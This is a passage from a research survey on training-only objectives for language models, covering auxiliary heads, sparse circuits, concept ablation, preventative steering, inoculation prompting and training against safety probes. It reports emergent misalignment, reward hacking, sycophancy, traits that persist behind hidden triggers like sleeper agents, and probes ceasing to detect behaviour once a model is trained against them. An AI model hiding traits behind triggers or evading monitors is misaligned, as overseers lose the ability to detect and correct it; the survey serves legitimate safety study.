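Even in a bottleneck, a concept's name may not describe the information that the final layer takes from it. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* includes a placebo control for this problem, called leakage. The control shuffles the concept labels among the training images before retraining each model, so the label "has wings" is no longer related to whether an image shows wings. If a model's answers depend on what the concepts mean, its accuracy should fall to chance.

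On CIFAR-100, the latent-class model and the standard yes-or-no bottleneck both fell to 1 per cent, which is chance for 100 classes, and the stochastic version fell to 5 per cent. The label-free bottleneck still scored 65.3 per cent, about the same as with the real labels. Its final layer takes continuous numbers as input, and several hundred of these can carry a lot of information about an image whatever they are named. The shuffled test is a little unfair to this design, which normally filters out poorly learned concepts, because the filter would have removed all of them.

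A separate test with real labels supports the same conclusion. The label-free model classified 86.7 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Correcting 50 of the 143 concepts, chosen at random, lowered this to 77.8 per cent. The same corrections raised the yes-or-no model's accuracy from 86.8 to 89.3 per cent. True concept values should help a model that relies on the concepts. Part of the drop may come from the edit, which replaces a continuous activation with a typical value. Still, the two tests together are good evidence that the label-free model's answers depend on more than the concepts it displays.

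A person reading the concept layer would have seen sensible names and mostly sensible values. But being able to read the concepts did not show that the model's decisions were based on them, even though the architecture was designed to guarantee this.

### Physical-signal heads in world models

Heads used only during training provide a more direct test. In *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models*, Zhu, Penachio and colleagues (2026) worked with world models, networks that predict how a scene will change after an action. An encoder turns each image into a list of activations z, and a predictor estimates the next z from the current one and the action. The main loss is the squared error of that estimate. A network could reduce this error to zero by giving every image the same z, so a second loss keeps the representations spread out.

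Zhu and colleagues found that this isn't enough. In one simulated task, the model has to move a red ball to a target without hitting a white ball that bounces around by itself. The representations varied from image to image, as the second loss requires, but they tracked only the white ball. Leaving out the red ball doesn't necessarily raise the prediction error, because the predictor only has to predict what z contains.

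The remedy was a small auxiliary head that predicts where the objects are. Its target is

$$y = \sum_i \big[\cos(W^\top b_i),\ \sin(W^\top b_i)\big]$$

where b_i gives the position and size of the box around object i, and W is a fixed set of frequencies. Adding up the objects means that two identical balls can swap places without changing the target. The positions come from the simulator, so they are privileged information that serves as an extra output, like Caruana's laboratory results. The head is removed before the model plans. It has only two layers, because with slightly deeper heads the encoder started to omit objects again. A deeper head can presumably do more of the work itself and leave less for the trunk.

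To measure the effect on the representation, the researchers took pairs of images and computed how far apart the objects were in the two images, how far apart the two representations were, and the correlation between these distances. For the ball tasks, the table gives the correlation for the red ball.

| Task | Planning success (%), without → with head | Correlation, without → with head |
|---|---|---|
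| One white ball | 1.1 → 92.4 | −0.010 → 0.431 |
| Three white balls | 2.7 → 81.2 | −0.004 → 0.405 |
| Six white balls | 1.9 → 67.2 | 0.017 → 0.380 |
| Push-T (pushing a block) | 91.2 → 95.2 | 0.138 → 0.144 |
| Two Room (navigation) | 84.0 → 86.0 | 0.410 → 0.425 |
| Reacher (a jointed arm) | 84.8 → 89.6 | 0.010 → 0.008 |
| OG-Bench Cube (moving a cube) | 66.4 → 70.0 | 0.020 → 0.003 |

The ball results are dramatic, and the method of planning suggests why. The planner tries out many sequences of actions and picks the one whose predicted final representation is closest to that of the goal:

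$$\text{cost} = \|\hat z_{\text{final}} - z_{\text{goal}}\|^2$$

Suppose the red ball's position changes z by at most 0.01 and the white ball's by up to 1. A linear probe could still read the red ball's position from noise-free activations by multiplying the small signal by 100. But the planner compares raw distances in z, so the red ball's position would barely affect its choice of actions. Zhu and colleagues' correlation is therefore closer than a probe to measuring how much the planner uses the position.

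The correlation still isn't a reliable guide to planning success. In the last two tasks, planning succeeded most of the time with a correlation near zero, and the head improved success slightly while the correlation fell. The correlation is measured on random pairs of images, which are mostly far apart, so it can easily miss whether distances are right close to the goal, which may be all a planner needs. The researchers suggest that the head may have improved the representation in some other way, or that the model learned these tasks by "brute-forcing" them without much physical structure. They did not erase object positions from the representation and plan again, which would help to decide between these explanations.

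In scenes with one white ball, the head also lowered the correlation for that ball from 0.42 to 0.33, perhaps because information about the red ball displaced some of the information about the white one. A placebo head with shuffled positions would be useful, mainly for the four tasks with small gains. The gain on Push-T is about ten of 250 planning attempts.

### Networks that predict their own activations

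The target of an auxiliary head can also come from inside the network. In 2024, Premakumar and colleagues trained image and text classifiers to predict some of their own activations alongside the class label, which they called self-modelling. They reasoned that a network trained to predict itself would become simpler. It did by their two measures, as its weights were more tightly clustered and the estimated number of parameters it effectively used fell.

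Neither measure corresponds to any of the four senses in the table at the start of this section, and a network's self-prediction loss can fall without the network becoming easier to understand. For example, halving every activation in a layer and doubling the weights applied to those activations leaves the classifications unchanged, but can reduce the squared error of the self-prediction to a quarter of its value. Some of the benefit may therefore resemble that of weight decay. To find out whether self-modelling makes a network readable, researchers would have to compare circuits, probes or edits in matched networks.

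### Training with almost all weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI aimed directly for small circuits by training transformers on Python code with most of the weights forced to zero. After each update, the training program kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. It gradually reduced the number it kept, until about 1 weight in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. A milder rule kept about 1 activation in 4. Some sparsity in the activations helped, but too much worsened the trade-off between ability and interpretability.

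This is another boundary case, because it is a constraint rather than an additional loss and its result stays in the deployed model. If training continued without the constraint, many of the zero weights would soon become non-zero, because the gradients are not sparse.

To measure interpretability, the researchers wrote 20 small tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it when every other component was fixed at its average activation. When a sparse model and a dense model were equally good at predicting code in general, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller.

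The quotation-mark circuit has 12 components and 9 connections, few enough to follow by hand:

1. In the first layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark.
3. The head copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where it determines which closing mark the model writes.

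Gao and colleagues checked that the models use such circuits. Performance on a task remained good when they kept only its circuit, and collapsed when they removed only the circuit. They also correctly predicted a new mistake from one circuit, which shows more understanding of the model than a probe's accuracy could. To decide whether a list in the code is nested inside another, the model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. With made-up numbers, two brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 40 give 0.05, less than the 0.1 from a single bracket in 10. A long nested list should therefore look like a flat one, and the complete model did fail on long lists in this way, as did dense models of similar ability.

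Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of the same ability, partly because graphics chips are built to multiply dense blocks of numbers. The team struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero made circuits smaller but predictions worse. Wider models with the same number of non-zero weights had smaller circuits and made better predictions. Longer training also improved predictions, but it generally made circuits larger and so harder to interpret.

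The examples are also favourable. The researchers picked three circuits to study in depth because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. In harder tasks, a concept was often still spread over several components that also had other functions.

No one is likely to build a leading model this way, so Gao and colleagues also tried using a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained a sparse model alongside a finished dense model, with small translation layers called bridges between the two. Extra losses train the sparse model and the bridges so that either model can continue a computation from the other's translated activations. In one test, the researchers changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which then became much more likely to write the other mark. A second example worked less well. The training doesn't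 change the dense model, so it is no more readable than before, but people have a better tool for reading it.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the work from circuits to single weights. It studies one of the sparse coding models, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model with about 70 million parameters. A substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in the sparse models could be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in the dense models.

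## Experiments that steer which features a model learns to rely on

Often several features predict the training answer equally well. A model can then reach the same training loss by relying on any of them, and which one it relies on shows only in new situations where the features predict different answers.

Suppose a network sorts objects into two bins. In the training data, every red object is a cube and goes left, and every blue object is a ball and goes right. Sorting by colour and sorting by shape both give perfect accuracy on this data, but they put a red ball in different bins.

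Let c be 1 for red and −1 for blue, and let s be 1 for a cube and −1 for a ball. The trunk encodes colour with strength a and shape with strength b, and the head computes

$$\text{score} = w_c\,a\,c + w_s\,b\,s$$

A positive score means left. Training aims for 1 on red cubes and −1 on blue balls, so it fixes only the sum of the two contributions, w_c·a + w_s·b. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the strength of its input. If both weights start at zero, they grow in the ratio a to b, and the contributions settle at

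$$\text{colour: }\frac{a^2}{a^2+b^2}\qquad\qquad \text{shape: }\frac{b^2}{a^2+b^2}$$

With a = 1 and b = 0.2, colour contributes 0.96 and shape 0.04, so a red ball scores 0.96 − 0.04 = 0.92 and goes left. If a training-only objective, such as a head that names the shape, raises b to 2, colour contributes 0.2 and shape 0.8, so the red ball scores −0.6 and goes right. Both networks score exactly 1 on a red cube, so the change doesn't show up on the training data. The example fixes the trunk while the head trains, whereas real networks train both at once. It still shows how an extra loss can change which features a model relies on without improving its training performance.

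### Agents that predict explanations

In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021) built this situation in a simulated room. A reinforcement-learning agent had to pick the odd one out of four objects. During training, one object was unique in colour, shape and texture, so the agent could use any of the three. In the test, one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture, while the fourth was a distractor.

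Some agents had an extra head that generated short explanations. The simulator supplied the correct text, which described the object the agent was facing or explained why its choice was right or wrong. Each agent's explanations mentioned only one kind of feature. The rewards were the same for all agents, and none needed language in the test. The table shows how often agents chose the object that was unique in each feature.

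| Feature | Chosen without explanations (%) | Chosen after explanations of that feature (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 55.4 | 95.5 |
| Shape | 24.2 | 87.5 |
| Texture | 15.4 | 86.2 |

Without explanations, the agents preferred colour, the easiest of the three features to learn. When trained with explanations, they mostly relied on whichever feature the explanations described. Each figure is an average of only three runs, but the effects are large. The groups with explanations also serve as controls for one another because they had the same extra head and the same kind of text. Extra supervision in general therefore can't explain why one group relied on shape and another on texture.

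A placebo control on a related task supports the same conclusion. Training agents to predict random explanations, unrelated to the objects in the room, did not help them. Giving them the real explanations as inputs instead of targets did not help either. This fits the contrast between Caruana's pneumonia network, which had to predict its privileged information, and TRAM, whose extra head received it as input.

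Lampinen and colleagues measured the agents' choices, though they describe the explanations as shaping the agents' representations. Because the test separates the features, it gives good evidence about which property of the objects the agents used. It can't show whether the trunk came to encode shape more strongly, as in the example with the bins, or whether the part of the agent that selects actions changed. The explanation loss also stayed on until training ended, so it is unknown how long the preference would last without it.

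There is less evidence for language models. Lampinen and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Hase and Bansal that found no improvement when language models were trained with explanations as targets. Researchers have since trained language models on similarly confounded data, but mostly with other interventions.

### Blocking a direction while the model learns

Concept ablation fine-tuning and preventative steering change the forward pass (the computation from input to output), and inoculation prompting changes the input text. None of them adds a term to the loss, but they are relevant because developers use them only in training. Any lasting effect must therefore be in the weights, as with a head that is discarded after training.

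Casademunt, Juang and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning in 2025. It has four steps:

1. Collect the model's activations on text and search them for directions that correspond to recognisable concepts.
2. Choose the directions that the finished model should not rely on.
3. Fine-tune as usual, but remove those directions from the activations every time the model runs.
4. Deploy the model without the removal.

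If the columns of a matrix V are the chosen directions, each with length 1 and at right angles to the others, step 3 replaces the activations h with

$$h' = h - VV^{\top}h$$

The same operation applies to the gradient during the backward pass. In the example with the bins, blocking colour forces shape to contribute the full 1. The weight on colour receives no gradient and stays at zero, so the network still sorts by shape without the block.

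This works only if the block covers every usable encoding of the concept. Suppose the researchers miss a second, weaker encoding of colour in the trunk, with a strength of 0.4. It competes with shape, which has a strength of 0.2, and the contributions become 0.8 for colour and 0.2 for shape, so the network sorts by colour again. *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay from Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks, makes this objection to a related method that removes a concept's direction from the gradient alone. If fitting the data requires a concept, the essay argues, the model will eventually find another way to express it. The essay gives no measurements for this, and it names concept ablation fine-tuning among the company's inspirations.

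The main test case was emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. A model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, may start giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. Casademunt and colleagues reported that ablation made such answers about ten times rarer without hurting performance on the training task.

Ablation did less well in a broader comparison, *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026), which tested several methods in nine set-ups with models from five families. In each set-up, the training data showed one trait the model should learn and one it should not. On average, ablation gave a worse trade-off between keeping the wanted trait and suppressing the unwanted one than either preventative steering or inoculation prompting. The confidence intervals are wide, and the ranking varied between set-ups.

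*Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) fine-tunes a model of clinical text while blocking features found with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into thousands of simpler features. Blocking features related to artifacts improved predictions, while blocking the same number of features related to mortality, a useful control, made them worse. So the benefit depended on what the blocked features encoded, not just on restricting the model. The researchers chose the features by looking inside the network, but they again measured accuracy as the outcome.

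### Supplying the trait with a vector

Preventative steering, the opposite of blocking, adds the unwanted trait to the activations during training so that the weights don't have to produce it.

Goodfire's essay uses the example of texts that solve mathematics problems in pirate speech. A model trained on them gets better at mathematics and starts to talk like a pirate. Suppose that fitting the texts requires a score of 1 for each trait, and the model starts at 0 for both. If an added vector supplies 0.9 of the pirate speech, the weights have to learn only the other 0.1, along with all of the mathematics. Removing the vector then leaves the model with a score of 0.1 for pirate speech and 1 for mathematics.

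The same trick would fail for the bins. Colour and shape both predict the same answer, so a vector that supplies 0.9 of it leaves only 0.1 for the weights to learn, 0.096 through colour and 0.004 through shape. The network would hardly learn to sort. Supplying a trait therefore works best when the wanted and unwanted parts of the data affect different aspects of the output.

The vectors come from work by Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) on persona vectors, which are directions in activation space that correspond to character traits such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains how to extract one from nothing more than a description of the trait in words. The procedure collects activations from responses with the trait and from responses without it, and takes the difference between the two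 averages:

$$v = \bar h_{\text{with trait}} - \bar h_{\text{without trait}}$$

It does this at several layers and keeps the vector that steers the model most strongly. Developers then steer the model with this vector at strength c during fine-tuning and stop steering before deployment.

Chen and Arditi recommended the method because it preserved scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) examined what else it changed. The team fine-tuned three models on data that taught sycophancy or hallucination (making things up), with values of c from 0 to 3. Without steering, the models showed the trained trait in 89 to 100 per cent of cases. The middle columns of the table show how much of the trait remained at the highest strength. The last column shows the share of harmful requests from the HarmBench test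 that succeeded after training on the hallucination data, without steering and at the highest strength.

| Model | Sycophancy left (%) | Hallucination left (%) | Harmful requests that succeeded (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9 | 94.6 | 61.0 → 22.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8 | 77.3 | 72.3 → 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4 | 70.0 | 91.2 → 6.3 |

Steering against hallucination changed the models' refusals much more than it changed hallucination. Most of the change in refusals had occurred by c = 1.25, where all three models still hallucinated in over 96 per cent of cases. General knowledge and coherence barely changed, so a developer who checked only those and hallucination would have missed the change in refusals.

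This welcome side effect may not be entirely a side effect. The hallucination data seem to have weakened the models' refusals, since far fewer harmful requests succeeded after training on the sycophancy data (8.2 per cent on Llama). The vector may therefore have stood in for some of what the hallucination data taught besides hallucination. Steering can also have the opposite effect. Steering against sycophancy raised the success rate of harmful requests on Llama to 11.9 per cent, although a second safety test on the same model improved slightly. Each figure comes from a single run. Tang and colleagues suspect that the persona vectors overlap with whatever controls refusal, but they tested only behaviour and did not measure the overlap inside the trained models.

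### Supplying the trait with a prompt

Inoculation prompting, which two groups introduced in October 2025 in papers that share a main title, has a similar effect. The developer puts a one-sentence instruction asking for the unwanted trait in front of each training example, fine-tunes on the otherwise unchanged data, and then drops the instruction. This is meant to keep the instruction's effect out of the weights, which is the opposite of what context distillation is meant to do.

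Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, rewrote the answers to school mathematics problems in Spanish and in capital letters. GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on these, learned both habits and used them on unrelated questions. When the training examples carried the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the fine-tuned model almost never answered in Spanish but still often wrote in capitals. An instruction about capitals suppressed the capitals instead of the Spanish. The Spanish instruction also made GPT-4.1 learn the capitals less well, but this didn't happen with a smaller Qwen model.

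The sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets, one of which contained only unusual tastes in art and music. The models still learned the narrow behaviour in the data, such as writing insecure code.

Removing a training prompt at test time might by itself weaken whatever the model learned, because the test then differs from the training. The placebo controls mostly rule out this explanation. For the insecure-code data, Tan and colleagues compared an instruction that mentions subtle errors in the code with a nearly identical one that says only that users often ask for code. The second instruction had no protective effect. The content of the prompt therefore mattered a great deal here, whereas in on-policy self-distillation a solution to the wrong problem had worked as well as a solution to the right one.

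An experiment in *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) came closest to the one with confounded objects by Lampinen and colleagues. Llama 3 8B was trained to rate the sentiment of restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, every review that mentioned ambiance had a rating of 3 or 4, and every other review had 0, 1 or 2. The test data reversed this, so a model that relied on ambiance would do badly. An instruction to rate reviews higher if they mention ambiance recovered most of the accuracy lost to the misleading cue. Instructions that named a different concept, such as food, did much worse. Ambiance is a rival cue, as colour was for the bins, but it only narrows the rating to two or three values, so the model still had to learn to use the rest of the review to choose among them.

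Small changes in a prompt's wording can matter a lot. In a test with sycophantic answers to mathematics questions, changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if…" made the prompt much less effective. Wichers and colleagues suggest as a rule of thumb that the more strongly a prompt brings out the trait before training, the better it protects. In four of their five tests, the correlation was between 0.57 and 0.90. The fifth used a base model that didn't follow instructions, so no prompt brought out the trait and the rule couldn't be applied.

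MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) later applied the method to reinforcement learning on production tasks, where it cut the emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75 to 90 per cent.

### Traits that stay behind a trigger

An inoculated model may still have the trait and show it only in certain contexts. Tan and colleagues found that other system prompts could bring it back fairly easily. Riché and colleagues searched for such triggers more systematically, using prompts that don't ask for bad behaviour. Some had the same structure as the inoculation prompt, some reused its key words, and some negated it. Even "You are not a malicious, evil assistant" could make an inoculated model misbehave. Training had apparently tied the trait to features of the prompt, much as it tied the bad behaviour of Hubinger and colleagues' sleeper agents to a date.

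Their alternative replaces the prompt with an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to the model. They first train the adapter on examples of the unwanted trait alone. They then freeze it, leave it attached, and train a second adapter on the mixed data. Finally, they discard the first adapter and deploy the model with the second. Unlike a prompt, an adapter can be trained to produce a trait that the model would refuse to show or can't yet show.

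In one test, the training data was French encoded with a letter-shifting cipher. The goal was for models to learn to speak French but not to use the cipher. Models trained with inoculation adapters learned to speak French without reliably learning the cipher, even though the training data contained no plain French words. An inoculation prompt didn't prevent the model from learning the cipher.

The basic version of the adapter left no new triggers in the three set-ups where prompts had left many, and an automated search didn't find any either. It also kept less of the wanted trait. Two refinements that let the model adjust the adapter's strength kept more of the trait, but some triggers came back.

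These experiments also included placebos. A frozen adapter with random weights of the same overall size made no difference to what the model learned. An adapter trained on an unrelated trait suppressed the unwanted trait in several set-ups, though much less than the right adapter did, and it also weakened the wanted trait. So part of the effect probably comes from the mismatch between training and use. All of these tests looked only at what the models wrote, so they can't distinguish a model that has lost the trait from one that still has it behind a trigger nobody has found. Probes or erasure tests might be able to tell the two apart.

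### Penalties on unintended change

Suppressing a trait requires knowing which trait to suppress. A penalty can instead hold the model in place wherever it isn't supposed to change:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in A}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x),\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here π_θ is the model in training, π_0 is a frozen copy from before training, and A is a set of texts on which the model should behave as it did before training. The KL divergence, D_KL, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they match. This objective is fully training-only, with no head to discard.

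In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues compared seven methods of this general kind. In one experiment they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice. They wanted a model that gives bad advice on medicine but behaves well everywhere else, and they had only about 300 examples of good behaviour. Adding these to the training data made the model slightly less aligned on general questions. Giving them more weight improved alignment but worsened performance on the medical task. A KL penalty on the same examples gave a much better compromise between the two.

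A likely reason is that the penalty starts at zero and has an effect only when the model drifts. Ordinary training on the examples pushes the model towards their exact wording from the first step, even if the model has not become worse. The penalty also compares probabilities for every possible next token, so 300 examples provide more information than they would in ordinary training.

The researchers conclude that the simple KL penalty beat more sophisticated methods. That is roughly right, but in the medical experiment direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, did about as well. In a second experiment, training Gemma 2B to find greatest common divisors on data in which the user was always right made it sycophantic. Gradient projection, which removes from each update the part that would affect the examples of good behaviour, gave the best single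 result in that experiment. Results varied widely between runs, so this ranking is uncertain.

Riché and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about the KL penalty. It came last among the established methods, even when they picked the best of three strengths separately for each set-up. The two studies had different goals. In their medical experiment, Azarbal and colleagues wanted to keep bad behaviour inside one subject, and a penalty that stops all generalisation does that well. Riché and colleagues wanted one trait to spread to new situations and another not to, and a penalty on unrelated text holds back both. They also used neutral text where Azarbal and colleagues had used examples of good behaviour. A developer who wants to contain a change has reason to try a KL penalty, but it can't hold back one trait learned from the data while letting another spread.

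The choice of texts also matters. In the sycophancy experiment, Azarbal and colleagues found that only examples about greatest common divisors could prevent sycophancy on that subject, while examples from more distant subjects failed.

One of their seven methods acts directly on the representation by penalising the squared difference between the old and new models' activations, at every hidden layer, on the examples of good behaviour. It looked promising in the sycophancy experiment. The training program measured these activations at every step, but the researchers report only behaviour, so it is unknown how far the penalty preserved activations on other texts.

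Reward models offer a case with a discarded head. A reward model scores answers so that another model can learn from the scores. Developers usually make one by replacing the output head of a language model with a head that gives a single number, then fine-tuning on pairs of answers that people have compared. Nothing in this process maintains the features that the language model used for writing text, and the scores may come to depend on shortcuts in the comparisons. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, kept the old head during training and gave it a loss of its own:

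$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{reward}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{text}}$$

In the simplest version, L_text trains the old head to generate the preferred answer, although the finished reward model doesn't need that head to score answers. Reward models trained this way judged unfamiliar kinds of comparison more accurately and were harder for a model in training to exploit. The paper's title attributes these improvements to the hidden states, which is plausible, but the evidence is mainly the quality of the scores.

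### Choosing what preference data teach

Most of these experiments used small datasets built to contain an obvious flaw. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler et al., 2026) instead uses Dolci, a standard public preference dataset, and models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. It also proposes a single explanation for why steering, inoculation prompts and changes to the reward work.

Training on preferences raises the probability of an answer y to a question x according to its reward r. With a penalty of strength β for moving away from the original model π_0, the best possible outcome is

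$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Suppose that a plain answer and one full of bold type are equally likely at first. Both earn 1 for being correct, and people's liking for bold type adds another 1 to the second. With β = 1, training makes the bold answer e (about 2.7) times as likely as the plain one. The developer can subtract a score for bold type from the reward, which Bhalla and colleagues call reward shaping:

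$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,s(x,y)$$

With s = 1 for the bold answer and λ = 1, the two answers stay equally likely. Alternatively, a steering vector or a prompt can make the bold answer 2.7 times as likely during training. The model then already fits the preference, so training doesn't push the weights to change, and the advantage disappears when the vector is removed. Bhalla and colleagues say the intervention has "explained away" the concept.

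The argument assumes that the reward is a sum of independent concepts, but the concepts in the experiments were not independent. When the researchers tried to reduce one formatting habit (bold type, emoji, tables, long dashes or horizontal lines), the others usually declined too. Many of the directions seem to have captured a general preference for heavily formatted text. Features from a sparse autoencoder were more specific but reduced the target habit less.

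Four narrower habits were even harder to reduce, including flattering users who ask about physics and inventing links to sources of help on sensitive topics. The best intervention reduced all four on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically reliable.

Dolci also contains examples of compliance with harmful requests, and training on it made models refuse such requests less often. Reward shaping reversed this most consistently. Inoculation prompting did not consistently help, though it worked on simpler data. In reward shaping, s can come from a probe on the model's activations, and there is disagreement about whether developers should train on such readings.

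Steering failed at first, and the researchers looked inside the models to find out why. They had added a refusal direction to the activations while the model trained on the preferred answers, hoping to strengthen refusal. After training, they added the same direction to the finished models at increasing strengths and recorded how often each one refused. The direction had less effect on refusal in the model trained with steering, and recomputing it from that model restored only part of the lost effect. This is the clearest causal test in this section of an internal feature after the intervention was removed.

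The preferred answers in Dolci sometimes comply with harmful requests. If a vector pushes the model towards refusal while it trains on such an answer, the model can reduce its loss by learning to ignore the vector. Bhalla and colleagues therefore moved the steering to the rejected answers, some of which were refusals. The vector then accounted for the refusals that the data were teaching the model to avoid, so training put less pressure on the weights to unlearn them. This version worked better, and the refusal direction kept more of its effect.

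## Losses placed on safety-related activations

A developer who has a probe for toxic or deceptive text can train the model against the probe's reading. This is the most disputed use of a training-only objective for safety, because safety researchers also want to use probes to check finished models, and many expect a probe to stop being a good check once a model has been trained against it.

### A penalty on a probe's output

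Suppose a linear probe estimates the probability p that a model is writing toxic text. The simplest penalty adds that probability to the main loss:

$$L = L_{\text{main}} + \lambda\,p, \qquad p = \sigma(w\cdot h + b)$$

Here h again stands for the activations, and σ turns the probe's score into a probability. Training changes the model's weights and usually leaves the probe's w and b alone. The penalty reaches the activations as

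$$\frac{\partial(\lambda p)}{\partial h} = \lambda\,p(1-p)\,w$$

so each update pushes h back along the probe's own direction. The push is strongest where the probe is undecided. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but about 0.01 at p = 0.99, so text that the probe is almost sure about gets a push 25 times weaker than a borderline case.

An auxiliary head's loss falls when a feature becomes easier to read from the trunk. A probe penalty falls when the probe's output falls, which may happen because the model writes less toxic text or because that particular probe no longer detects it. Training against a detector can make it less reliable without removing the behaviour.

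### Moving harmful inputs somewhere else

Representation rerouting needs examples of harmful text but no probe. Zou and colleagues introduced it in 2024, in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. They kept a frozen copy of the original model and compared its activations, h₀, with those of the model in training, h_θ:

$$L = c_1\max\big(0,\ \cos(h_0(x_{\text{harm}}),\,h_\theta(x_{\text{harm}}))\big) + c_2\,\big\|h_0(x_{\text{safe}})-h_\theta(x_{\text{safe}})\big\|$$

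The first term turns the activations on harmful text away from their original direction, and the second keeps the activations on harmless text where they were. During training, the weights c₁ and c₂ shift the emphasis from the first term to the second.

If a harmful text originally produced the activations (1, 0), the first term starts at 1 and reaches 0 once the activations point in any direction at least 90 degrees away, such as (0, 1). The hope is that a model in such an unfamiliar state can't continue writing the harmful text.

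Zou and colleagues reported that rerouting greatly reduced harmful output with little loss of ability. Later evaluations generally found that it made models harder to misuse, but protected them less against attackers who adapted to it than the first results had suggested.

A probe trained before such a loss was applied is unreliable on the resulting model, just as an old prediction head is unreliable once the trunk has changed. If the activations for harmless texts have not moved, those for harmful texts may even be easier to distinguish from them than before, and a new probe could learn the distinction.

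### Old probes and new ones

A frozen probe keeps the w and b it had before training, so the penalty applies to only one direction. A developer can instead refit the probe to the model's current activations, say every 100 steps, and penalise the new reading each time. If the feature moves to a different direction but is still linearly decodable, the refitted probe can detect it there, so the penalty discourages any linearly decodable representation of the feature.

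In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, is for this reason more worried about regularly retraining the probe. He guesses that after training against a frozen probe, one could probably train a new probe that works, but he suspects that regular retraining would make the method more effective.

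A probe can become inaccurate during training even when the model isn't trained against it. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studies ordinary reinforcement learning, with no probe in the reward, on problems whose answers either can or cannot be derived. In the easier version of the task, a probe on the starting model distinguished the two kinds with 99 per cent accuracy, and positive scores meant "derivable". In the ten collapsed runs that started from that model, the same probe, left unchanged, gave underivable problems average scores between 2 and 13, so at its original cutoff it would classify a typical one as derivable.

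The probe still ranked the problems almost as well, because derivable problems scored between 22 and 27 on average. The AUC, the chance that the probe scores a random derivable problem above a random underivable one, was between 0.92 and 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Moving the cutoff would therefore repair most of the damage. Evidence that a penalty spoiled a probe would have to show a larger decline than this.

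### Gradients through a probe, and probe scores as rewards

A penalty in the loss sends a gradient through the probe and into the activations. In reinforcement learning, the probe can instead supply the reward r(y) for a response y. Training then follows

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\,r(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big]$$

where π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model gives y as its response to x. The reward enters as a plain number, and the formula never differentiates it. Training makes high-scoring responses more likely, but it gets no information about the direction in which to push the activations.

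If the probe uses the activations of the model being trained, a shift in those activations can change a response's score even when the text stays the same. Only a change in the text can alter the score if the probe instead uses the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the response.

### Training a small model against toxicity probes

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, tried both approaches on Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model without alignment training. The model responded to toxic comments from online discussions, and a separate text classifier labeled each response as toxic or non-toxic. Each probe was a logistic regression trained on 500 examples, using layer 20 activations averaged over each response.

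In supervised fine-tuning, the model trained on 10,000 toxic comments with the penalty λp, and the gradient passed through the frozen probe. The other method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), passed no gradient through the probe. The original model wrote five responses to each prompt, and the ones the probe scored least and most toxic became the better and worse answers.

The original model gave toxic responses to 22 or 23 per cent of prompts. The last three columns of the table give post-training AUCs for the probes used in training, held-out probes fitted beforehand on other data, and new probes fitted to the finished model.

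| Training | Toxic responses (%) | Training probes | Held-out probes | New probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, no penalty | 38 | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning, 1 probe | 35 | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Fine-tuning, 10 probes | 35 | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |
| DPO, text classifier | 11 | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, 1 probe | 14 | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, 10 probes | 15 | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

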